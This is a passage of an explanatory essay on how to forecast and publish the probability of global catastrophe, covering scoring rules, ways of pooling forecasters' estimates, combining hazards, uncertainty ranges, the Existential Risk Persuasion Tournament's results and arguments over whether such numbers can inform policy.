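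A forecaster may also be tempted to ignore private information, such as an important article in an obscure language, if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to 61%. The method is therefore weakest when very few people know something, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

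Cheating and laziness are easier to handle. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the work. To make this harder, an organiser can keep membership anonymous, monitor the discussions, use more than two teams, or score each person against randomly chosen forecasters. Requiring regular contributions and giving prizes for the best explanations should discourage people from doing too little.

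Another approach is to ask forecasters what a panel will say in five years about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. This still rewards predicting opinion, but that opinion can reflect five more years of news. The panel can't answer if a catastrophe destroys it first, so forecasters must estimate the risk during those five years separately. If they put that risk at 0.5% and expect the surviving panel to say 4%, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 0.5% + 99.5% × 4%, or about 4.5%.

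### Should underestimates cost more?

Underestimating the risk of a catastrophe could lead to far more deaths than overestimating it. Some scholars therefore want a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates more heavily. Others argue that this would ruin the forecasters' credibility.

Ordinary proper scoring rules penalize overestimating a small probability more than underestimating it by the same factor. As the earlier table shows, if the true probability is 1%, reporting 10% adds five times as much expected loss as reporting 0.1% under the logarithmic rule, and a hundred times as much under the Brier rule. A forecaster who doesn't bother to work out a small probability therefore risks less by guessing low, though one who has formed a belief still gets the best expected score by reporting it.

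An asymmetric scoring rule would distort forecasts. Suppose an organiser multiplies the penalty by ten whenever the catastrophe happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% would then minimise their expected penalty by reporting 9.2%. Readers could try to reverse the distortion, but only if they knew that every forecaster had responded to the rule in the same way.

Karger and colleagues think such rules would confuse and exasperate forecasters. They would rather forecasters report what they believe and officials decide afterwards how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to prepare for one that never comes.

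Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe that an official thinks would cause a $1 trillion loss. If the honest forecast is 1%, she should pay up to $10 billion for the safeguard. A colleague who thinks the loss would be ten times worse can use the same forecast and pay up to $100 billion. If the scoring rule has raised the forecast to 9.2%, the first official will pay up to $92 billion, because she counts the severity of the disaster twice, once in the forecast and once in the loss.

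Karger and colleagues also predict that people who think catastrophe is imminent will be the most in favour of asymmetric rules, and the most willing to overstate risks while insisting their figures are sincere. Surveys could test whether such people favour these rules, but it would be much harder to show that they were exaggerating, because a sincere high estimate looks like a strategic one.

A heavier penalty could, however, help correct the incentive to report too low a probability. If a forecaster expects only a 50% chance of receiving her score after a catastrophe, doubling the penalty makes 1% her best report again. The organiser would have to know each forecaster's estimate of that chance, and these estimates would probably differ. No multiplier would work for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

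## Combine forecasters and hazards into one number

If 50 people each estimate the probability of four hazards, they produce 200 numbers. To turn these into one figure, a publisher has to combine different people's estimates of the same hazard and then combine the hazards, which takes different arithmetic. If one forecaster gives nuclear war a 5% chance and another gives it 3%, the average of 4% is a reasonable compromise. But if nuclear war has a 5% chance and a pandemic has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one of them is at least 5%, so averaging would give a number that is too low.

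### Five forecasts and three answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1% and the arithmetic mean is 12.2%. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p):

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This converts back to a probability of about 1.0%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the rule is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

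The choice of rule usually matters much less than it does for the catastrophe, where the highest answer is twelve times the lowest. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes a hypothetical meteorologist in Florida whose hurricane models give chances of 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is 25%, the geometric mean of odds gives 31% and the arithmetic mean is 35%, so the governor would probably make the same preparations in each case.

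The next table shows how each rule responds when one of the five forecasters changes her mind.

| Change | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Lowest forecast falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 1% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| Middle forecast rises from 1% to 3% | 3% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Highest forecast rises from 50% to 90% | 1% | 1.6% | 20.2% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried forecasters. The main advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives low forecasts as much influence as high ones. If an insider has good grounds for saying 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean barely changes. The geometric mean also fits well with updating on news. If a treaty expires and all five forecasters double their odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas under the arithmetic mean they rise by only about half.

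The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the opposite case, that an extreme forecast doesn't always come from better evidence. One expert might give every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin, although the first expert's number is far more extreme. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of war may have seen a military plan that the others haven't.

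The essay also notes that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount. This happened in the XPT, where five of the 157 people who estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 answered exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Without the zeros, and converted to annual risks, the forecasts have an arithmetic mean of 0.165%, a median of 0.029% and a geometric mean of 0.014%. The choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of twelve, as in the invented example.

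Which rule is right depends on why people disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the answer is 55%. The geometric mean is correct in other cases, such as when two sources with independent evidence each report log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

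Disagreement about catastrophe is often like the Cambridge example. Some forecasters think AI will transform the economy within decades, others don't, and only one side can be right. An official who can't tell which should use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities to decide how much to spend, because expected losses are proportional to probability. If she thinks the person who said 50% is careless, she should use another rule.

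Records of past forecasts are only partly helpful for choosing a rule to combine forecasts. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the average logarithmic score (higher is better) was −0.409 for the geometric mean of odds, −0.417 for the median and −0.438 for the arithmetic mean. But that comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it can't show which rule works best when some forecasters say one in a hundred and others say one in ten thousand.

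The median is probably the best choice for a main figure that the public has to trust. If 50 forecasters all say 1% and one switches to 100%, the arithmetic mean rises to almost 3% but the median stays at 1%. The publisher should print the arithmetic mean beside the median, because a median of 1% and a mean of 12.2% would show readers that a minority of forecasters is very worried.

### Weighting and extremising

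A publisher can also weight some forecasters more than others. In the example, counting the forecaster who said 0.1% three times lowers the median to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds to 0.5% and the arithmetic mean to 8.8%. The median moves furthest because the extra weight changes which forecaster is in the middle.

On the Metaculus questions, weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the scores more than changing the pooling rule did. That makes sense on a site where some forecasts are months old, but a panel whose members all answer in the same week has no old forecasts to discount. Equal weights are also easier to defend for now than weights based on past accuracy, which would require the publisher to assume that success in forecasting elections and oil prices carries over to catastrophes.

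Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains why this can help. Forecasters often have different information, and each is cautious because she has only her own. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, one model is given a picture, another is given the accompanying text, and both move from 50% to 80%. If their evidence is independent, the correct combined forecast is 94%, but any average of the two would be 80%.

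The 2015 paper shows that when forecasters' information differs, a small push is more likely to improve the forecast than to harm it. Tammet and colleagues also cite two studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that a version of extremising beats plain averaging, but for forecasts of quantities, not probabilities.

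Extremising is dangerous for very small probabilities. A power of 1.5 turns the pooled 1.0% into 0.1%, and a power of 2.5 turns it into 0.001%. When analysts tried both on Metaculus questions, 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, while 1.5 improved it on a more recent set. One objection was that the site's forecasters had been underconfident before 2020 but had since become much better calibrated, so a power that suited old questions might make forecasts on new ones worse. There are no resolved questions about global catastrophes from which to choose a power.

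Extremising can push the pooled forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and each discovers independent evidence that doubles the odds. Both now say about 1%, and the right combined answer is about 2%. Extremising with a power of 1.5 would give 0.1%, because it treats 1% as a move down from 50% when it was a move up from 0.5%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) deals with this by including the starting probability in the pooled forecast. That is sound if the forecasters share a starting probability, but people who forecast catastrophes often disagree about it, so a publisher should not extremise the pooled figure.

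### Choosing the rule before seeing the answers

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters how likely a person in London was to die in a nuclear explosion within a month. The group combined the forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which gave 3.1 in a million with all the forecasts included and 24 in a million without the highest and lowest. It chose the second figure, "given the extremity of outliers", and put the first in a footnote.

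Samotsvety had a good case for leaving out the extreme forecasts, since the lowest was one in ten billion. But doing so changed the answer almost eightfold, and the group made the choice after seeing the forecasts. It disclosed both results and had no obvious reason to prefer the higher one. A publisher whose announcements make headlines would find it harder to persuade sceptics that it had chosen the rule on its merits.

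A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast arrived at a risk about ten times higher, and Samotsvety thought the pooling method accounted for a factor of 1.5 to 3 in the disagreement. The expert had started from Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of a 0.38% annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, which is an arithmetic mean of several earlier estimates. Pooling the same estimates by the geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%.

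Before collecting any forecasts, a publisher should announce its pooling rule, its weights, and how it will handle zeros, outliers and missing answers. If it later finds a better rule, it can publish results under both rules for a year or two so that readers don't mistake a change of method for a change in the danger.

### When two groups differ tenfold

Suppose the domain experts' median is 10% and the superforecasters' is 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, but perhaps nobody on the panel believes either number. The median of the whole panel depends on how many people are recruited from each group. With 60 superforecasters and 40 experts, it will probably be close to the superforecasters' figure. If the publisher adds 30 experts, it may jump towards the experts' figure even though nobody has changed their mind.

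A combined figure would also suggest a consensus that Karger and colleagues couldn't produce in four months of discussion, so the two groups' figures should be at least as prominent as the combined one.

Still, an official has to choose one budget. If she thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5% and she should pay up to $55 billion for a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss. If she trusts the superforecasters three times as much, the probability is 3.25% and her limit is $32.5 billion. She can do this calculation herself if she has both groups' figures, but not if she has only the 5.5%. If the publisher also wants a single number, it should always give each group half the weight, so that recruiting more people from one side doesn't change the result.

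The choice of averaging rule matters less for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity than for extinction. The two XPT groups gave median probabilities of 20% and 9% for such a catastrophe by 2100. The arithmetic mean of these is 14.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 13.6%. For extinction caused by AI, on which the groups' medians differed eightfold, the same two rules give 1.7% and 1.1%.

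### From separate hazards to a total

Suppose the panel has agreed on a 5% chance of catastrophe from nuclear war this century, 3% from a pandemic and 2% from AI. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 90.3%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.7%.

The hazards are unlikely to be independent, but this has a limited effect on the combined risk. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely futures, five contain a nuclear catastrophe, three a pandemic and two an AI catastrophe. If no future contains more than one catastrophe, ten futures contain one. If the pandemics and AI catastrophes occur only in futures that also have a nuclear catastrophe, the number is five. So if the three separate risks are correct, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 5% and 10%, however the hazards are related. Tammet and colleagues give the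 same limits for two events, where the chance of at least one can't be lower than the larger risk or higher than the sum of the two.

The limits are further apart when there are more hazards. If ten hazards each carry a 1% risk, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and it would be 9.6% if the hazards were independent. Adding small risks therefore gives a total close to the independent case, and that total can't be too low if the separate risks are right and the list is complete.

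A long list of hazards can also produce an alarming total simply because it is long. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) studies the chance that a civilisation survives its early dangers and becomes long-lived. In one of its models, the threats are independent, and the chance of surviving each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The average chance of surviving one threat is then a half, and the average chance of surviving N threats is 1/2^N. With five threats it is about 3%, even before the paper applies its doomsday argument. Splitting one threat into two would halve the calculated chance of survival without making the world any more dangerous. Anyone who adds hazards to a list should therefore estimate the probability of each one, not give every new entry the same default.

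The order in which the publisher pools forecasters and adds hazards also matters. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts who know that exactly one of three events will happen. Each gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, so the total falls more than 2 percentage points short of 100%. Medians can fail in the same way. The publisher should therefore ask each forecaster for her own total and pool those totals, instead of pooling the answers for each hazard and adding them up.

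### Holz's interaction terms

Holz, the chair of the Clock's board, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about how much the links between hazards matter. He had begun to write out the "doomsday equation" he mentioned to Shapira, with its terms, how they interact and a starting probability for each, and he called the exercise sobering. He said each hazard alone gave a reasonable-sounding number, but "the interaction terms are critical", and even very mild couplings changed the results radically.

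This can be true despite the 10% limit, because the limit applies only if the separate risks stay the same. A coupling can raise the risks themselves. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 5%, but has in mind a century without a great-power crisis. If there is a 40% chance of such a crisis, and the risk of war would then be 15%, the real risk is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%

If the pandemic and AI risks stay the same, the total, assuming independence, rises from 9.7% to 13.5%. If a crisis also triples those two risks, for instance because governments stop sharing disease data and rush AI systems into service, the total is 16.7%.

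Feedback can have a much larger effect. If three sources of tension each start at 1 on some scale, and each point on one adds 0.3 points to each of the other two, all three settle at 2.5, the solution to x = 1 + 0.6x. If the coupling is 0.4 instead of 0.3, they settle at 5, and at 0.5 they never settle. Holz didn't say whether his equation contains a loop like this, but it would explain how a mild coupling could change the result radically.

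It would also make the result hard to trust, because nobody can measure whether such a coupling is 0.3 or 0.4, and in this example the difference doubles the level of tension. Researchers could still use an equation to see which links matter most, and so which to study first.

Adding an interaction term can also count crises twice. A forecaster who was asked for the chance of nuclear war, allowing for everything that might happen, should already have included them, so her 5% is an average over calm and troubled futures. The correction applies only to estimates that assume the rest of the world stays calm.

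In the interview, Holz gave no formula, list of terms, starting probabilities or coupling strengths, and he didn't say that his personal estimate of 30 to 50% came from the equation. He hoped the equation might eventually inform the setting of the Clock. Once critics can put in their own values, they can test his claim about mild couplings by seeing how much the answer changes.

### One total or several gauges

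A single total is easy to remember and includes dangers that nobody has named. But like the Clock, it can hide offsetting changes. If the risk of nuclear war falls from 5% to 4% while the risk of a pandemic rises from 3% to 4%, the total stays at 9.7%. A health ministry that watched only the total would miss the one-third increase in pandemic risk.

Separate gauges for each hazard would show both changes. They would also let a reader who distrusts the AI forecasts ignore them and use the rest. But more gauges produce more false alarms. If each of ten gauges has a 5% chance of moving noticeably in a given year through noise alone, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, and journalists will probably write about that one. Readers may also add up gauges that overlap.

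The total is better as the main figure, with a few gauges underneath for the same event and period. The publisher should sort deaths by what killed people, so that the gauges don't overlap, and include a gauge for all other causes. A separate gauge for the chance of a great-power crisis would be useful, because a crisis could raise several of the other risks at once. It shouldn't count towards the total, because it measures a condition and not a catastrophe.

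### What a range means

Holz gave Shapira a distribution instead of a single number, and many scientists would likewise put a range around an estimate. For a measurement such as the mass of a star, the range shows where the true value probably lies. A subjective probability already expresses uncertainty and may have no true value. A range around it can still be informative, but the publisher has to explain which of three things it shows.

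The range may show disagreement between people. In the example with five forecasters, the full range is 0.01% to 50%, and the second-lowest and second-highest forecasts are 0.1% and 10%. This range is easy to calculate, but it depends on who is on the panel. It differs from the statistical margin of error around a median, which shrinks as more people answer. In the XPT, the top of the 95% interval around a group's median for extinction was only two to five times the bottom. Among the nonzero individual forecasts, converted to annual risks, the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the 5th. A reader who saw only the interval around the median would think the forecasters nearly agreed.

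A range may instead show how sensitive one estimate is to its assumptions. In the crisis example, the risk of war is 7% if the chance of a crisis is 20% and 11% if that chance is 60%. Readers can see from this range that the chance of a crisis is worth studying. But the range covers only the assumptions that someone thought to vary, so a model with a serious structural mistake can still have a narrow range.

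Third, the range could show how far the forecaster expects to revise her estimate. She might say 1% now, and give an 80% chance that her figure next January will be between 0.6% and 1.8%. This kind of range is the most useful for deciding whether to wait. If next year's evidence could move the estimate to 0.2% or 5%, a government might delay an expensive, irreversible decision and pay for research first. It has little reason to wait if the estimate will almost certainly stay close to 1%. Outsiders can also check after a year whether the new figure fell inside the range, although a forecaster might avoid revising her estimate beyond the range to protect her record.

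Holz said he would be shocked by a figure below 20%, which could imply a range of either of the last two kinds. He saw "no possible argument" for such a figure, which suggests that no reasonable assumptions would produce one, but "shocked" suggests that he doesn't expect to learn anything that would bring his estimate that low. Samotsvety's 2022 forecast also contains ranges of different kinds. The range of 7 to 61 in a million around its main estimate shows how much the forecasters disagreed after the group removed the extremes. Clay Graubard, who reviewed the work, gave a 3% chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine, with a range of 1 to 8% that shows his own uncertainty about the estimate.

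A publisher could print "1%, with half the panel between 0.2% and 4%" and, on a separate line, the range in which it expects next year's figure to fall. If the forecasters disagree strongly and none expects to learn much in a year, the panel's range might stay wide for decades while the range for next year's figure is narrow.

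## Test whether the number can be trusted

A panel can publish its method, its median and its disagreements and still be wrong by a factor of ten. The most direct check is to wait and see how often global catastrophes happen, but that is hopelessly slow. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual probability at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99.9% chance if the first is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Over n such years the factor is

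(0.999/0.99)^n

Suppose the annual probability of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 1%. The 81 years from 1946 to 2026 favour the lower figure by only about 2 to 1, and it would take about 331 years without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, but by then the warning would be too late. Smaller differences are even harder to test. A publisher might announce a change from 0.5% to 0.55%, but it would take almost 6,000 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower of those figures by 20 to 1.

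War researchers have the same problem, even though they have many more events to work with. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that wars with at least 10 million casualties come 136 years apart on average, with huge variation, so seventy years of relative peace are weak evidence about the chance of a third world war. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates a world in which the underlying danger of war never changed, and finds that the calm since 1945 would have to last about another 100 years before researchers could clearly distinguish it from luck.

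A publisher therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. It can check whether its forecasters are right about smaller events, whether their answers are logically consistent, whether they give the same answer when asked again, and whether other methods lead to a similar figure.

### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored nearly the same. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

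Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but the median didn't beat the trend rule.

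Losing to the no-change rule is weaker evidence against a forecaster of catastrophes than it seems. The rule always puts the probability of a catastrophe at zero, so its record will be perfect until a catastrophe happens, and it will give no warning of that one.

Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI, including on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). They also greatly overestimated progress in two climate technologies.

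| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | Higher than expected | Gave the outcome 9.3% | Gave it 21.4% |
| MMLU score | Higher than expected | Gave the outcome 7.2% | Gave it 25% |
| QuALITY score | Higher than expected | Gave the outcome 20.1% | Gave it 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | Gave the outcome 2.3% | Gave it 8.6% |
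| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | Expected $4.50 | Expected $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | Expected 0.32 million | Expected 0.60 million |

If the four AI questions were independent, the outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the ratio between the products of the two groups' probabilities. But a single surprise, faster progress in language models, may explain all four outcomes. In that case the questions count as roughly one, and the ratio is less than 3 to 1. The superforecasters were closer than the experts on both climate technologies. Correctly predicting that AI would win a mathematics medal also doesn't show that a forecaster can predict whether it will kill people.

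More recent scores for AI forecasts show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had. Some worried forecasters have overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

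Accurate forecasts of AI test scores also don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AI's consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high" during the year, and it did. A publisher choosing early events to score should therefore prefer ones close to the harm, such as a failed attack with an engineered pathogen, over test scores.

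### Accuracy and worry were unrelated

In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each of the long-term risks. This is the most important XPT result for anyone replacing the Clock.

This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant, because luck plays a large part in anyone's score on 38 questions. Suppose skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores and has a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of risk. The scores would then have a correlation of only 0.15 with low estimates, which a study of about 160 people could easily miss.

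A publisher can't currently defend an annual probability of 0.1% by citing its forecasters' good records, because other forecasters with equally good records would say 1%. Checking records helps keep careless people off the panel. The gap between the participants and the public was ten times the gap between the best and worst groups of participants. But good records give no reason to prefer one careful forecaster's estimate of catastrophe to another's.

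More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including ones on global temperature, deadly public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, because both groups considered that likely.

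The 2030 results should also show whether the people who were accurate over three years are still accurate over eight, and whether their views on extinction differ from other forecasters'. If they do, a publisher will have a reason to give some forecasters more weight, though it will still be assuming that skill over eight years extends to forecasts for 2100.

### How accuracy falls with distance

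Forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they look, at a rate that depends on the subject. Few people have made precise long-range forecasts, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warns that people may have stopped collecting the data needed to judge even those. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from earlier failed predictions.

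*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review of technology forecasts in which 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. The drop is worse than it looks, because the review allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, which is 18 months for a forecast five years ahead and six years for one 20 years ahead.

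*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test of political forecasts. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely each of 21 countries and other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Tetlock and his colleagues scored the answers after the last period ended in 2022.

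The score is the average squared error, so zero is perfect and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear proliferation, specialists scored 0.034 and the other participants 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, and errors grew with the forecast horizon two and a half times as fast as they did on proliferation.

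So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit the samples were small and the answers hurried. They also project that even over a hundred years, the proliferation specialists would still beat someone who always says 50%. But always saying 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Someone who said no new country would declare itself a nuclear power in 25 years would have scored 0.12.

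The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two periods. But that doesn't help anyone choose a figure for the century, because the groups' forecasts agree over that longer period. The specialists' lead also depended on there being no nuclear war. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their error would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that an unexpected disaster will always ruin the record of whichever group most firmly dismissed it.

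*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) gives a general reason why forecasting skill disappears at long range. If all current knowledge carries little information about a distant outcome, even the best possible forecaster can hardly improve on the base rate. Nuclear proliferation was still predictable 25 years ahead, but nobody knows how far ahead global catastrophe is predictable, and its base rate is also uncertain.

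### Coherence, stability and agreement

Tetlock's data offer some support for checking whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Most people raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. The proliferation specialists, who were the most accurate, also gave 10-year and 25-year estimates closest to those implied by their five-year estimates. This evidence comes from a few specialists on one subject, but the check takes so little effort that a publisher should run it anyway.

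Checking whether estimates are stable can reveal large errors even when there are no outcomes to compare them with. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of its questions, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from one in 20 to one in 15 million. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of those answers was wrong by a factor of more than 800. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, suggests that each format anchored people to numbers they associate with it, since everyday percentages seldom go below 1% and odds of "1 in X" bring lotteries to mind.

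A publisher can also ask a random part of the panel the same question again after two uneventful weeks. If the median moves from 0.5% to 0.7%, a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% the following year would be too small to report as news.

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if the methods are independent and each could have given a different answer. A fault tree that gives 0.4% doesn't support a panel's 0.5% if the people who filled in the tree had already seen the panel's figure. A very wide estimate doesn't test the panel's figure either. In *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, Sandberg (2015) used the years without a nuclear war to calculate an annual probability of 1.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%. That interval contains the specialists' 1997 figures, which imply about 0.5% a year, but it would also contain almost any other figure a panel was likely to give.

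### The case against a number

Sandberg made this calculation and then advised people not to rely on it. He thinks 1.4% sounds very exact but depends on a list of doubtful assumptions, at least one of which is probably wrong. The largest dangers come from people, so they change with technology and society, and forecasts about them can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. He considers ordinary probability estimates misleading for such dangers. He suggests it may be better to acknowledge the uncertainty, compare what we know with the risk we are willing to accept, and call the danger "unacceptably high".

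His own interval shows when this works. If a society accepts a risk of at most 0.01% a year, even the bottom of the interval is more than three times that limit, so people can agree that the risk is unacceptable without agreeing on its size. If the limit is 1%, the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable risks, and the phrase hides that uncertainty.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a more thorough case about human extinction from AI. They see three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic:

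- She could point to the frequency of similar events, but there are none. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution reveal nothing about whether people could control a superintelligent machine.
- She could derive the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates them to large ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.
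- She could ask the sceptic to trust her judgment because of her record. But if someone who is good at calling elections announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year, nobody should believe her.

They add that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it limits. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, those companies lose something now, and a forecaster's hunch, even a correct one, isn't a justification that every reasonable person has to accept.

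The biases also seem to push estimates upward. Worried people are probably overrepresented among the experts, and in some circles giving a high "p(doom)" has become a way to show commitment. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities can carry over to combined forecasts, so averaging may not remove it. titotal describes a man who puts the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption within 50 years at 5%, because he knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks a lower figure would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

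Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one could detect such a bias from a record of past forecasts. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, reliably showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

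These totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a chance below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that unlikely, roughly a thousand would be enough under either rule. In general, a few hundred independent rare events can provide as much evidence in one year as a single annual risk provides in centuries. AI programs could help answer so many questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance declines on other kinds.

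Rare-event questions could therefore show that a panel habitually exaggerates small probabilities. The objection still holds for the panel's AI estimate, which these questions couldn't confirm because an advanced AI system may have little in common with the bridge collapses and minor coups the panel practised on.

### What the defenders reply

Governments act on beliefs about unique events whether or not anyone writes those beliefs down. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of reducing a nuclear stockpile, a decision that depends on what the people making it think will follow. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would certainly prevent a possible $1 trillion loss in the coming year. A government that understands this and refuses to pay is acting as if the chance of the loss is below 0.1%. If the government published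 that figure, critics could at least argue with it.

The same reply applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know what would increase it. A government that took only precautions worth having anyway would also be treating the risk as negligible whenever it rejected an expensive one.

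Vague words can also hide large disagreements. One adviser may call a danger "unacceptably high" because she puts it at 0.05% a year, and another because he puts it at 5%. They would sign the same statement and then disagree about nearly every budget. Hickman (2024) responds directly to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked at Metaculus. She argues that probabilities let people track who is usually right about AI progress and can be used alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. Her argument holds for forecasts that resolve, but the essay also supports that kind of AI forecasting.

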